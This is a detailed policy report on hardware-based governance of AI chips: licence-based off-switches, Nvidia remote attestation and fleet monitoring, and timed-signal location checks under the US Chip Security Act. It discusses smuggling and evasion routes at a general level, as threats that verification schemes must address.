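A chip that ran continuously for five years would use 268 of these licences, which may be too many for existing hardware. The firmware design records used licences by blowing tiny fuses in the chip. Each fuse can be blown only once, so the owner cannot erase the record, but Petrie thinks a current chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses, each licence must last about 18 days to cover five years, and with only 30 it must last two months.

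At the effective speed assumed earlier (4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip), 100,000 chips do about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 18 days. That is the most they could do if the owner began a forbidden run just after a renewal and the regulator refused the next one. A refusal decided at a random moment would take effect after nine days on average, but a violator can choose when to start the run.

| Licence term | Licences per chip in five years | Work by 100,000 chips before a refusal takes effect (FLOP) | Same, with one spare licence stored (FLOP) |
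|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,826 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 6.8 days | 268 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 18 days | 100 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 30 days | 61 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 90 days | 20 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |

An 18-day term would keep a 100,000-chip cluster below 10²⁶ operations after its last approval, as long as the owner had no spare licences. A site with a million chips would reach 6 × 10²⁶ in the same time, more than the estimated total for Grok 4. The regulator could give larger sites shorter terms, but it would have to know which chips were working together. The licence doesn't prevent an owner from moving chips from several small sites into one large one.

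Shorter terms move the risk to the operator. In a large training run the chips constantly wait for one another's results, so one halted chip can hold up the rest. If each renewal has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, a job on 100,000 chips has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in each round of renewals. That means about 13 interrupted rounds a year with 18-day licences and about 230 with daily ones. Operators could keep spare chips ready and renew early, and many interruptions might last only minutes, but a failure rate that a regulator could tolerate for monthly renewals would be far too high for daily ones.

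### What renewal costs an operator

Switching off a chip erases the rest of its current licence. Petrie accepted this in the firmware design because saving the balance would need memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner cannot, which is difficult to build. The lost time matters little in itself, since the regulator can issue another licence, but the fuses are harder to replace.

If an operator restarts each chip once a month for maintenance, the chip uses two 18-day licences a month, because one runs in full and the restart ends the next after 12 days. It would reach its hundredth licence after 50 months, ten months early. Weekly restarts would use up all 100 in less than two years. Once the fuses are used up, the chip must either stop for good or accept licences it cannot mark as used. The regulator could issue 30-day licences to fit the monthly restarts, but it would then have to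 tolerate 10²⁶ operations after refusing a licence.

Embedded off-switches avoid this shortage. The main version uses random numbers, so it doesn't need a record of past licences. In an alternative version, each block would carry about 2,000 one-time memory bits, enough for a daily licence over five years. But in the main version, every chip starts with an allowance of zero and needs fresh approval each time it powers up. After a site-wide power cut, each chip would have to wait for the authority to answer its request before resuming work.

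Under the firmware scheme, the operator of a site with no outside connection can collect the chips' identity numbers once, send them to the regulator and carry the licences in by hand. Nothing else needs to leave the building unless the regulator demands proof that the chips have used their earlier licences. With embedded off-switches, each renewal requires sending out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per chip, or roughly a gigabyte for 100,000 chips. Petrie recognises that this may raise concerns about data leaks. Such concerns would be reasonable, because random numbers look much like encrypted data and a guard checking the outgoing disk could not easily tell whether someone had hidden stolen files in it. If licences were renewed daily, the site would also need a courier every day.

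The licensing service would need to be extremely reliable. Petrie calculates that if a million chips had a thousand blocks each, and every block needed two licences a day, an authority would have to sign about 23,000 licences a second. For network failures, Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. Losing the signing keys would be much worse, because the chips would never work again if an attacker destroyed every copy. Keeping backups in several places reduces that danger but gives thieves more places to steal the keys from, and a thief who succeeded could issue unlimited licences.

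Disputed refusals have received less attention than broken connections. Petrie leaves open who decides on licences and on what grounds. An operator that asks for a renewal on the last day may learn of a refusal only when its chips stop. Asking earlier gives more warning, but 18 days is still short for a legal challenge. Legion LegalTech took 11 days just to file its lawsuit over the June order.

A law could require the regulator to decide within a week and could treat its silence as approval. That would work for a paper permit, but a chip needs a signature, which it would not get if the regulator ignored the deadline. For the rule to work, a court or an independent body would need its own key to sign short extensions. None of the technical designs rules this out, and it would protect operators better than an appeal that takes longer than the licence lasts.

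### Spare licences, grace periods and slower chips

Spare licences protect compliant operators and violators alike from almost any interruption, because a chip that already holds its next licence doesn't depend on the server. Under the firmware design, they also have no calendar date, so an owner could store them for years and use them after a regulator had stopped issuing new ones. Petrie proposes making owners prove that their chips have used earlier licences before they receive more. A regulator could then allow only one spare, though the doubled figures in the table would then apply.

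A grace period lets a chip keep running for a fixed time after its licence expires. If the chip runs at full speed during that time, the effect for the regulator is the same as a longer licence, but the operator gets a clear warning that something has gone wrong and time to fix it. If the chip runs at reduced speed, the operator still gets the warning and the regulator gives up much less control. Ansari reports that RAND's version would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance instead of stopping it.

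| Remedy | Extra work by 100,000 chips after a refusal (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| One stored 18-day licence | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 14-day grace period at full speed | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 14-day grace period at 10 per cent speed | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 per cent speed for a whole year | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

At 1 per cent, 100,000 chips would need almost eight years to do 10²⁶ operations, and a million would need about nine and a half months, so the regulator would give up little. The operator would also gain little, because a service that normally keeps 100 chips busy would have the capacity of one. That may be enough to save work and find the fault, but customers would hardly notice the difference from a complete shutdown. Ten per cent for two weeks looks like a better compromise, because an operator could keep its most important services running while it argued with the regulator or waited for a repair.

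O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip without a licence could also lose one capability and keep the others, instead of slowing down equally at everything. If it lost its fast links to other chips, large training runs would suffer most, while a hospital running a small model on one machine might be unaffected. Cutting these links is becoming a less dependable way to single out large training runs as developers learn to train models over slow connections.

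Petrie and colleagues also propose a "bill of rights" for chips whose licences have lapsed, under which certain kinds of computing would always remain available. These could include work on clusters too small to be dangerous, or running models that an authority had approved as safe. Most chips that only run approved models might then never need a licence. But the guarantee is only useful if it is permanent, so if someone later found a loophole, or an approved model turned out to be dangerous, the authority could not reliably withdraw the permission.

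A regulator can also protect operators by making its service more dependable. Backup signing sites and tested procedures for delivering licences by hand reduce accidental stoppages without giving a violator any more time. But the regulator would have to pay for these, whereas under a short licence term the operator bears most of the cost of an outage.

### Who signs the licence

Whoever holds the signing key can shut down the chips by not renewing their licences. In this respect, licensing is more worrying for a buyer state than the June order, even though it acts more slowly. Lutnick had to write a letter, cite a legal basis and then answer questions from Congress. An authority that signs licences could cut off a foreign ministry's computers without accusing it of anything, or even by accident. If a budget dispute closed the agency for three weeks and nobody had arranged for renewals to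 continue, 18-day licences would lapse around the world.

The authority also learns from renewals how many chips each customer has. Because the meter counts cycles, the frequency of renewal requests shows how heavily the chips are used. It may also ask for the owner's identity, the chips' location and their purpose. An inspector would see more, but a defence ministry might still object to giving a foreign government a regular measure of its computing activity.

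CNAS allows either the manufacturer or a regulator to issue licences. Petrie advises against letting the manufacturer issue them, because it might approve a bad customer to avoid the embarrassment of refusing one. Petrie would have the manufacturer only deliver licences that a regulator has already signed. For a buyer abroad, the choice between a US company and a US agency matters less than it seems, because Washington can give orders to both.

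A local regulator would change more, because if France held the key for chips in France, no foreign official could stop those chips by withholding a licence, and French courts could review a refusal. The French government could still act against a company that broke its rules or a thief who took chips from a warehouse. But an exporting country would lose its protection against the buyer government, which could keep signing licences for chips that it had moved to a secret weapons programme. Local control therefore suits rules that both governments want to enforce against private companies, but not cases where the exporter distrusts the buyer government.

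Holding the key might not make the local regulator fully independent either. In the firmware design, the manufacturer signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key, so a later version could contain a different regulator's key. Owners could decline to install it, but the more secure architecture that CNAS sketches would block any chip whose firmware is out of date. The manufacturer, or a government giving it orders, could then stop the chips by withholding an update, regardless of who signed the licences.

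Embedded off-switches avoid that risk because the factory builds the public keys into the circuits, where nobody can replace them afterwards. A buyer would know for certain who could license its chips, but it could not move that authority to a new regulator after a change of government or alliance. A stolen key would also remain valid for as long as the chips lasted. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from a theft and allow a separate key for each buyer country.

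Several regulators could also sign licences jointly. Petrie mentions requiring signatures from all of them, or from a fraction such as two-thirds. With only an exporter and a buyer, no such rule satisfies both, because the exporter keeps a veto if both must sign, and the buyer can license whatever it likes if either signature is enough. Adding other countries allows a majority rule under which neither side can decide alone, but each must then trust the others to judge fairly and answer on time. A slow signer can have the same effect as one that objects, and Ansari lists unresponsive signers among the unsolved problems in designing joint approval.

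## Remote attestation: what Nvidia's chips can report about themselves

A government can also leave chips running and ask only for evidence about them. In remote attestation, a device signs a report about its identity, software or state, which a distant party can check. Nvidia built this feature for its customers as part of confidential computing, which encrypts data and code while a chip is working on them. For example, before a hospital sends patient records to rented chips in someone else's data centre, it wants proof that the machine is genuine and that the data centre's staff cannot read the records.

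### How a chip proves what it is

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with the H100's generation, which it calls Hopper. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the hardware behind it, and later generations follow the same basic procedure:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fixes a secret signing key in the chip, where software cannot read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
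2. At start-up, the chip loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed. It records measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware and settings. Any change to the firmware changes its fingerprint.
3. A verifier, such as a customer or a regulator, sends the chip a challenge in the form of a new random number.
4. The chip puts the number and its measurements into a report and signs it.
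5. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the random number. It then compares the measurements with reference values, the fingerprints that Nvidia publishes for its approved firmware and drivers.

Without the random number, an owner could save a good report in January and send copies of it all year, even after altering the chip.

Nvidia runs a cloud service that performs the last step, and other companies can build on it. Intel (2026), which offers its own verification service, published a sample result that contains each chip's model and unique identity, its firmware and driver versions, and an overall pass or fail. The result contains nothing about the AI model, the data or the person using the chip.

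### From one H100 to a rack of 72 chips

At first, Nvidia supported confidential computing on only one H100 at a time, which is of little use for training a large model. A later release covered a standard machine with eight H100s or H200s and the four switches that connect them. Nvidia left the traffic between those chips unencrypted to keep it fast.

Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts that traffic, again for up to eight chips. In the current generation's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, now in full production, the protected area spans 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors, according to Nvidia.

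A large training run still needs far more than one rack. A cluster of 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 racks, and valid reports from all of them would not show whether they were training one model together or each serving a different customer. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that encrypted links between chips could help a verifier work out which chips are connected, but they present this as a research problem.

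Even within a rack, someone has to confirm that the parts belong together. At a conference in June, the Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed this among the difficulties they had met. One danger is a relay attack, in which a machine forwards the challenge it receives to a genuine chip elsewhere and returns that chip's answer as its own.

### What a valid report proves

A valid report can sound like evidence that the owner is obeying the rules, but it supports a much narrower conclusion. Three claims need separate evidence:

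| Claim | Evidence needed | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| This is a genuine chip with approved firmware | The chip's signed report | Available now |
| This software is running on it | The chip's report, plus a report from the main processor about the software environment | Available in confidential mode, mainly for the state at start-up |
| This training run kept a rule | A trustworthy record of the run, covering for example its operations, data or methods | Research |

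Nvidia describes attestation of its AI chips as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. A genuine chip with that firmware passes attestation regardless of what it is computing.

To learn more about the software, a verifier also needs evidence from the machine's main processor. Certain Intel and AMD processors can measure a confidential virtual machine, a sealed software environment that the data centre's staff cannot inspect. Intel's service combines that evidence with the AI chip's report. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the check typically happens once, at start-up. If an approved program later loads a different one, the original report will not show this, so the verifier has to know in advance what the approved software can load.

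Proving that a training run followed a rule is harder still. To check a limit on computing work, the verifier needs a count of operations that the chips' owner cannot falsify. H100s already contain counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, and Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest option. But engineers designed these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari rates this approach the weakest against someone determined to cheat.

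Nvidia's full confidential computing mode gives the best evidence about software, but it turns off the performance counters that could measure how much computing is done. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia disables them because a snooper could use them to infer what a customer is doing. A future chip might keep the detailed counts secret and release only a signed total, but Nvidia's current design does not offer this.

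A count would also not be enough for rules about training data or methods. O'Gara and colleagues hope that hardware could one day support reports on these without exposing trade secrets, but list tampering, privacy and the variety of chip and network designs among the unsolved problems. For now, governments rely on what developers tell them. Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical means of checking a developer's figure for training compute.

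### Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor all their Nvidia chips in one place. The finished product, Fleet Intelligence, came out in May 2026 and is free. An operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine, and the agent sends readings to Nvidia's cloud.

By default, the agent sends data every minute, including power use, temperature, memory, errors, network activity and how busy each chip is. It also reports software versions, and once a day it runs an attestation check on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. According to Nvidia, H100s can use the monitoring but not this attestation check, although they can attest in confidential mode.

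The operator sees the results on a dashboard that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia keeps the data for 365 days unless the operator chooses another period, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. Nvidia also gathers anonymous fault data across all its customers to predict which parts will fail. Its attestation services separately collect internet addresses and each chip's unique identity, according to an Nvidia privacy notice.

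These readings can reveal much more than attestation does. Ansari cites research in which software identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, across ten model designs, from signals such as power use, network traffic and chip activity. Nobody has systematically tested such methods on operators who disguise their work, but anyone with minute-by-minute readings from an ordinary commercial site could probably tell when it was training a model. Nvidia offers the service for maintenance, and operators can leave out categories of data, turn off attestation or remove the agent. A company worried about disclosure could keep the daily pass-or-fail result and withhold most of the other data.

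Nvidia wrote in its announcement that its AI chips have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". According to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), the company also told Reuters that no feature lets Nvidia or anyone else disable a chip remotely, and that its servers cannot write data back to a chip.

Outsiders can check part of this by reading the agent's source code, which Nvidia has published, to see what the agent collects and whether it accepts commands. But they cannot use it to rule out hidden functions in the chip itself. The statement also describes the chips only as they are now, and a later firmware update could in principle add an off-switch.

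### Giving a report consequences

Attestation can be frequent and discloses little, and an operator can refuse it. If a report fails verification or never arrives, the chip keeps working unless a separate rule or mechanism stops it.

Confidential computing already has a commercial use. A developer can encrypt a model's weights and release the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. If a European operator held its own copy of Fable 5, for example, Anthropic could check that the operator's software included the classifiers before releasing the key.

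The operator would lose some independence in return. The keys that protect a chip's memory disappear when the chip resets, so after each restart the machine would have to pass attestation and obtain the model's key again. If the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold the key, the European copy would run only until its next restart. A European trustee could hold the key instead, if Anthropic and the US government agreed.

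Confidential computing also reduces performance somewhat. When Nvidia ran a large language model on Blackwell chips in tests, the mode reduced output by between 1 and 7.5 per cent, depending on the workload. The tests did not cover training.

A regulator could also fine operators whose reports fail, or renew a chip's licence only after receiving a valid report. The response delay would then be the time until the next report plus the time the regulator took to act. A manufacturer can also make reports a condition of supply, as Nvidia has with its new location rule for foreign cloud providers. An operator can still refuse to report, but it would then lose something it needs, such as the chip's licence or its supply of chips.

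### Hourly and monthly reports

A connected commercial site can move from monthly to hourly attestation mostly by changing settings. According to Nvidia's *Configuration* page, the fleet software can run the check as often as every five minutes. A regulator that received hourly reports would learn within an hour that a chip had stopped responding or was running unapproved firmware. It would also learn more about the operator's routine, such as when machines restart or go offline.

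The greater risk to the operator is the penalty for a missing report. Intel warns that its combined check returns no result if Nvidia's service is unavailable. If one missed hourly report counted as a violation, a short outage at Nvidia could put every honest site in breach at once. A regulator could avoid this by collecting reports hourly but acting only after, say, three days without one. In that time 100,000 chips could do about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of what they could do in a month.

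Neither schedule would detect a forbidden training run on approved chips, because the chips could pass every hourly check during the run.

A military site with no outside connection could not realistically report every hour, because someone would have to carry a new challenge in and the answers out 24 times a day. Giving the site a month's challenges in advance would not help, because it could answer all 720 on the first morning and then use the chips however it liked. A tamper-resistant clock inside the chip might solve this by stamping each report with the time. O'Gara and colleagues include clocks among the components they discuss.

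A monthly report is more practical. An officer could bring in one set of challenges and take out the signed answers after a security check. Collecting data without a connection is already routine, since Nvidia's fleet software has an offline mode that writes machine readings to local files. This mode does not by itself answer an outside verifier's challenge. But the operator could make forbidden changes after one report and reverse them before the next.

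A defence ministry might object even to one report a month. As with licence renewals, the verifier would learn how many chips the site had. The firmware versions in the report could also help an attacker, since Nvidia's dashboard uses them to list each machine's known security flaws. The ministry could check the reports itself and release only a pass or fail, but a foreign verifier would then have to trust the ministry. The reports would not show where the chips were, which requires a separate check such as a timed signal.

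### Relying on the manufacturer

Anyone who accepts one of these reports is trusting Nvidia, which installs the keys, signs the certificates and decides which firmware to approve. A foreign state has to believe that Nvidia gave keys only to genuine chips, kept no copies of those keys and approved no firmware that would produce false reports.

If the United States and China agreed to limit training runs and used attestation to check each other's Nvidia chips, Chinese officials would have to rely on an American company, subject to American law, to certify reports from US data centres. They would have good reason to refuse this arrangement, even if Nvidia had never done anything wrong.

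The dependence also affects a country that only wants to use the Nvidia chips it owns. If Nvidia revoked their certificates, perhaps on Washington's orders, the chips could still compute but would fail attestation. A bank or AI developer that sends data or decryption keys only to machines that pass would then stop using those chips. Attestation can therefore give Nvidia some power over a foreign data centre's business without a kill switch.

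Physical attacks by researchers have also weakened confidence in such systems. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia's confidential mode does not address "sophisticated physical attacks".

One proposed reply is to open the design to inspection. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source security processors, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, for their proposed enforcement hardware. Specialists from any country could then search the design for hidden functions. They would still need to confirm that the factory had followed the design, and someone would still have to install the keys and vouch for them.

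Independent verification is further along, but it still relies on Nvidia. By default, Intel's service forwards the AI chip's evidence to Nvidia for checking. Intel also offers a local checker that avoids this step, but it still needs Nvidia's reference values and information on revoked certificates. Intel is also a US company, so a European government that used its service would be adding a second American supplier.

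Nvidia publishes its reference values, so a government could build its own checker. Nvidia would then learn less about which chips the government was testing, and a brief fault in Nvidia's service need not interrupt the tests. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the chip runs the firmware Nvidia approved. To judge whether that firmware is trustworthy, the government would need to examine its code and confirm that the code produces the same fingerprint.

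Reports that users can read also protect the owner. An operator can have the open-source agent write sample output to a local file and see what would leave the site. Nvidia also offers signed inventory reports, which an operator can hand to a regulator or auditor. Nvidia says the signature proves that its service produced the file and that nobody has changed it since.

An attestation report does not prove that the operator's inventory is complete. The operator can limit the report to certain machines, places or dates, and machines without the software agent never appear in it. An owner of 10,000 chips could enrol 6,000 of them and still hand over a valid report. A regulator would need sales records or a physical count to find the other 4,000.

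## Checking where chips are: the US Chip Security Act

A signed report can show that a chip is genuine without showing which country it is in, and US export controls depend on the country. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions but has few ways to track a chip after the first sale. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was close to passing in early December 2026, would require a way to check whether exported chips have ended up in a forbidden country.

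### How chips reach China

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Epoch AI's middle estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power rather than the number of chips, so the two figures can both be right.

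All such estimates are rough because nobody knows how much of the smuggling has been exposed. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten schemes, which together set a minimum. The true total is twice that minimum if these schemes account for half of the trade, and ten times if they account for a tenth.

Feldgoise gives two reasons why smuggling is easy. Most AI chips that US companies sell abroad are made abroad and never pass through the United States, so American officers have little chance to intercept them. A chip may also pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the final user, and it can be diverted at any of these sales. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace several smuggling routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast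 Asia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a New York Times report of a vendor in Shenzhen arranging a single shipment worth more than $100 million.

Nvidia long played down chip smuggling. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of its large systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts.

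### Timing a signal

The leading method for checking a chip's location from a distance uses the speed of light. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared several methods and found this one the most promising in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. It needs a few trusted servers at known places, often called landmarks:

1. A landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
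2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The verifier works out the farthest point from which a reply could have arrived in that time.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

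If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 km. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A well-equipped cheat might use microwave or laser links through the air, which are about 50% faster than fibre, but even then the chip would have to be within 1,500 km.

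| Round-trip time to Singapore | Farthest the chip can be (by fibre) | What the verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | In Singapore or a nearby part of Malaysia or Indonesia |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Not in Shenzhen |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | Could just be in Shenzhen |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | Could be in most of China |

A slow reply proves very little about a chip's location, because delays have many causes. A chip in Singapore might take 50 milliseconds to reply because the network is congested, the cable route is indirect or the machine is busy. The verifier could conclude only that the chip is within 5,000 km, a range that includes both Singapore and Beijing. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it cannot prove that a chip is in China.

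A smuggler can easily delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so the chip can be made to look farther away than it is, but not closer. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that deliberate delay would expose the smuggler, because the area where the chip might be would grow suspiciously large. This works if legally held chips usually reply quickly. Where connections are poor, many of them would also reply slowly, so a slow reply would not distinguish a smuggled chip.

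The landmark also has to be closer to the chip than to forbidden territory. Hanoi is about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark in Hanoi would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China. A landmark in Singapore could never rule out China for a chip in Hanoi, because parts of southern China are closer to Singapore than Hanoi is.

At such short distances, the time the chip takes to sign its answer matters. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, a chip in the next room looks as if it could be 200 km away. The verifier could subtract the 2 milliseconds, but a cheat who found a faster way to sign could then hide the chip up to 200 km farther away. CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to a timing error of about a third of a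 millisecond, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

The most serious attack would be to extract a chip's secret key. Smugglers who managed this could put the key in a cheap device in Singapore that would answer every challenge promptly while the chip worked in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

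In another version of the method, the chip contacts servers as it starts up and does the timing itself. The owner of a private data centre could then set up impostor servers next to the chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the remedy, in which the servers also prove their identity to the chip.

### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would have required advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, these could include export certificates, software that authenticates the chip, and regular check-ins with a server to verify the chip's location. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion,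 tampering or unauthorised use.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the bill in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text and compares its deadlines with the original's. Rehman is not a lawyer and wants a stricter law, but the changes are clear from the wording.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 committee version |
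|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within 1 year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Assessment of "enhanced" mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Enhanced mechanisms judged appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the March deadlines became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027 and any enhanced ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. These are outer limits, so Commerce could move faster.

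The March version requires a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are already feasible when the law takes effect. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or something physical. Rehman counts about four options, any one of which is enough. Commerce would choose, and could require timed signals or accept periodic audits, which Rehman criticises because they need not be unannounced. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists attestations by companies as a third possibility. One government could therefore require every new chip to respond to signals, while another applying the same law could just collect paperwork.

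The committee also changed what companies must report. Under the March version, they would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. This is much broader than a duty to report credible evidence. A signal lost to a broken cable is not evidence of smuggling, but the chip's owner would still have to explain the loss or notify BIS. The change makes sense for timed signals, because a smuggled chip is more likely to stop responding than to send proof that it is in China.

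Under another provision, Commerce could maintain a record showing where each advanced chip sold abroad is and who is using it. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. A foreign defence ministry might object because the United States would hold a list of the ministry's chips.

The bill also has a clause against requiring kill switches or geofencing. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for the bill, quotes this clause when defending it. A geofenced chip stops working when it leaves a permitted area or can no longer confirm that it is inside one. Chips under the Chip Security Act would be fail-open, meaning that a chip that stopped responding to location checks would keep computing while its exporter and BIS tried to find out why.

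Congress has attached the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, shortly before Huang's hearing (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The House Armed Services Committee released the final text on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). On 9 December, The Business Times confirmed that the final House version included the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills. The package was not yet law, but the newspaper expected Congress to pass it within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

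### CSET's comparison of methods

Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published the most thorough comparison of the options in October 2026, in a report called *Tracking AI Chips*. They sorted the methods into five categories:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the chips
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools, which keep track of an owner's machines
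- geolocation, which covers satellite positioning, timed signals, and estimates from the networks a chip connects to

They then judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. For example, satellite positioning is hard to secure. GPS can place a phone within a few metres, but its signals are weak and a nearby transmitter can imitate them, so an owner who controls the building can feed a chip false coordinates.

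The committee's version of the bill allows more methods than CSET's security criterion would. Faisal describes the version in the defence package as allowing either location tracking or inventory monitoring. CSET recommends that BIS let companies use any method that meets its four criteria, which would exclude inventory tools in their present form. If Commerce accepted those tools anyway, exporters could comply with the law while a competent smuggler got past the check.

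The researchers compared the two qualifying methods by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any scenario. A likely reason is that most of the cost of timed signals is in setting up the system, and each additional check costs almost nothing, while an inspector has to travel to every site.

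Because the result holds across so many scenarios, it does not depend on one doubtful assumption about smuggling rates or salaries. But it still comes from a model, and it counts only the chips found. Inspectors who visit a site can find other evidence, such as altered serial numbers, empty racks or staff who cannot say who their customers are. CSET therefore still sees a role for physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results. The two methods work well together because timed signals can narrow thousands of sites down to the few worth visiting.

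Feldgoise says timed signals have serious weaknesses. They are accurate only to 20 miles and do not show who is using a chip. Voltgrid News also reports a warning that an opponent with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location. Location checks should deter some smugglers by forcing them to spend money on evasion, but Feldgoise considers it impossible to know how many. He does not expect any method to stop smuggling altogether, and the aim is to find and break up large rings.

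### Chips in the right place with the wrong user

A Chinese company does not need to smuggle chips if it can rent them. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia holds 10,000 chips, and each responds to a nearby landmark server within a millisecond. If a company in Beijing uses those chips over the internet, they will still pass every location check. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this a central objection to the bill. It argues that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases.

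IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates three questions that are often conflated in the debate: where a chip is, who has it or can use it, and what they are using it for. Of these, timed signals show only where the chip is.

Commerce addressed the second with a rule in November 2026. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), BIS wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Nvidia has said it will apply the rules on remote access worldwide and has asked Congress to give them a firmer basis in statute. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills in the defence package, also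 targets remote use of advanced chips by Chinese companies.

Licensing gives the United States more power over those five countries than location checks do, because an official can refuse the sale. It also affects honest buyers immediately. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American firm with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He supported the rule's purpose but worried about "vilifying an entire region".

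Nvidia's new requirement that foreign cloud providers use the Fleet Intelligence tracking software falls somewhere between the two. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from the machines' own readings and from signal delays. A buyer may therefore have to disclose more than it would to a landmark server, which needs only a signed number and a clock.

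Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Smugglers may have taken more than four times that number into China in two years. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date, no list of chip models and no penalty for operators who decline. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS would see the data outside an audit.

### The argument over the bill

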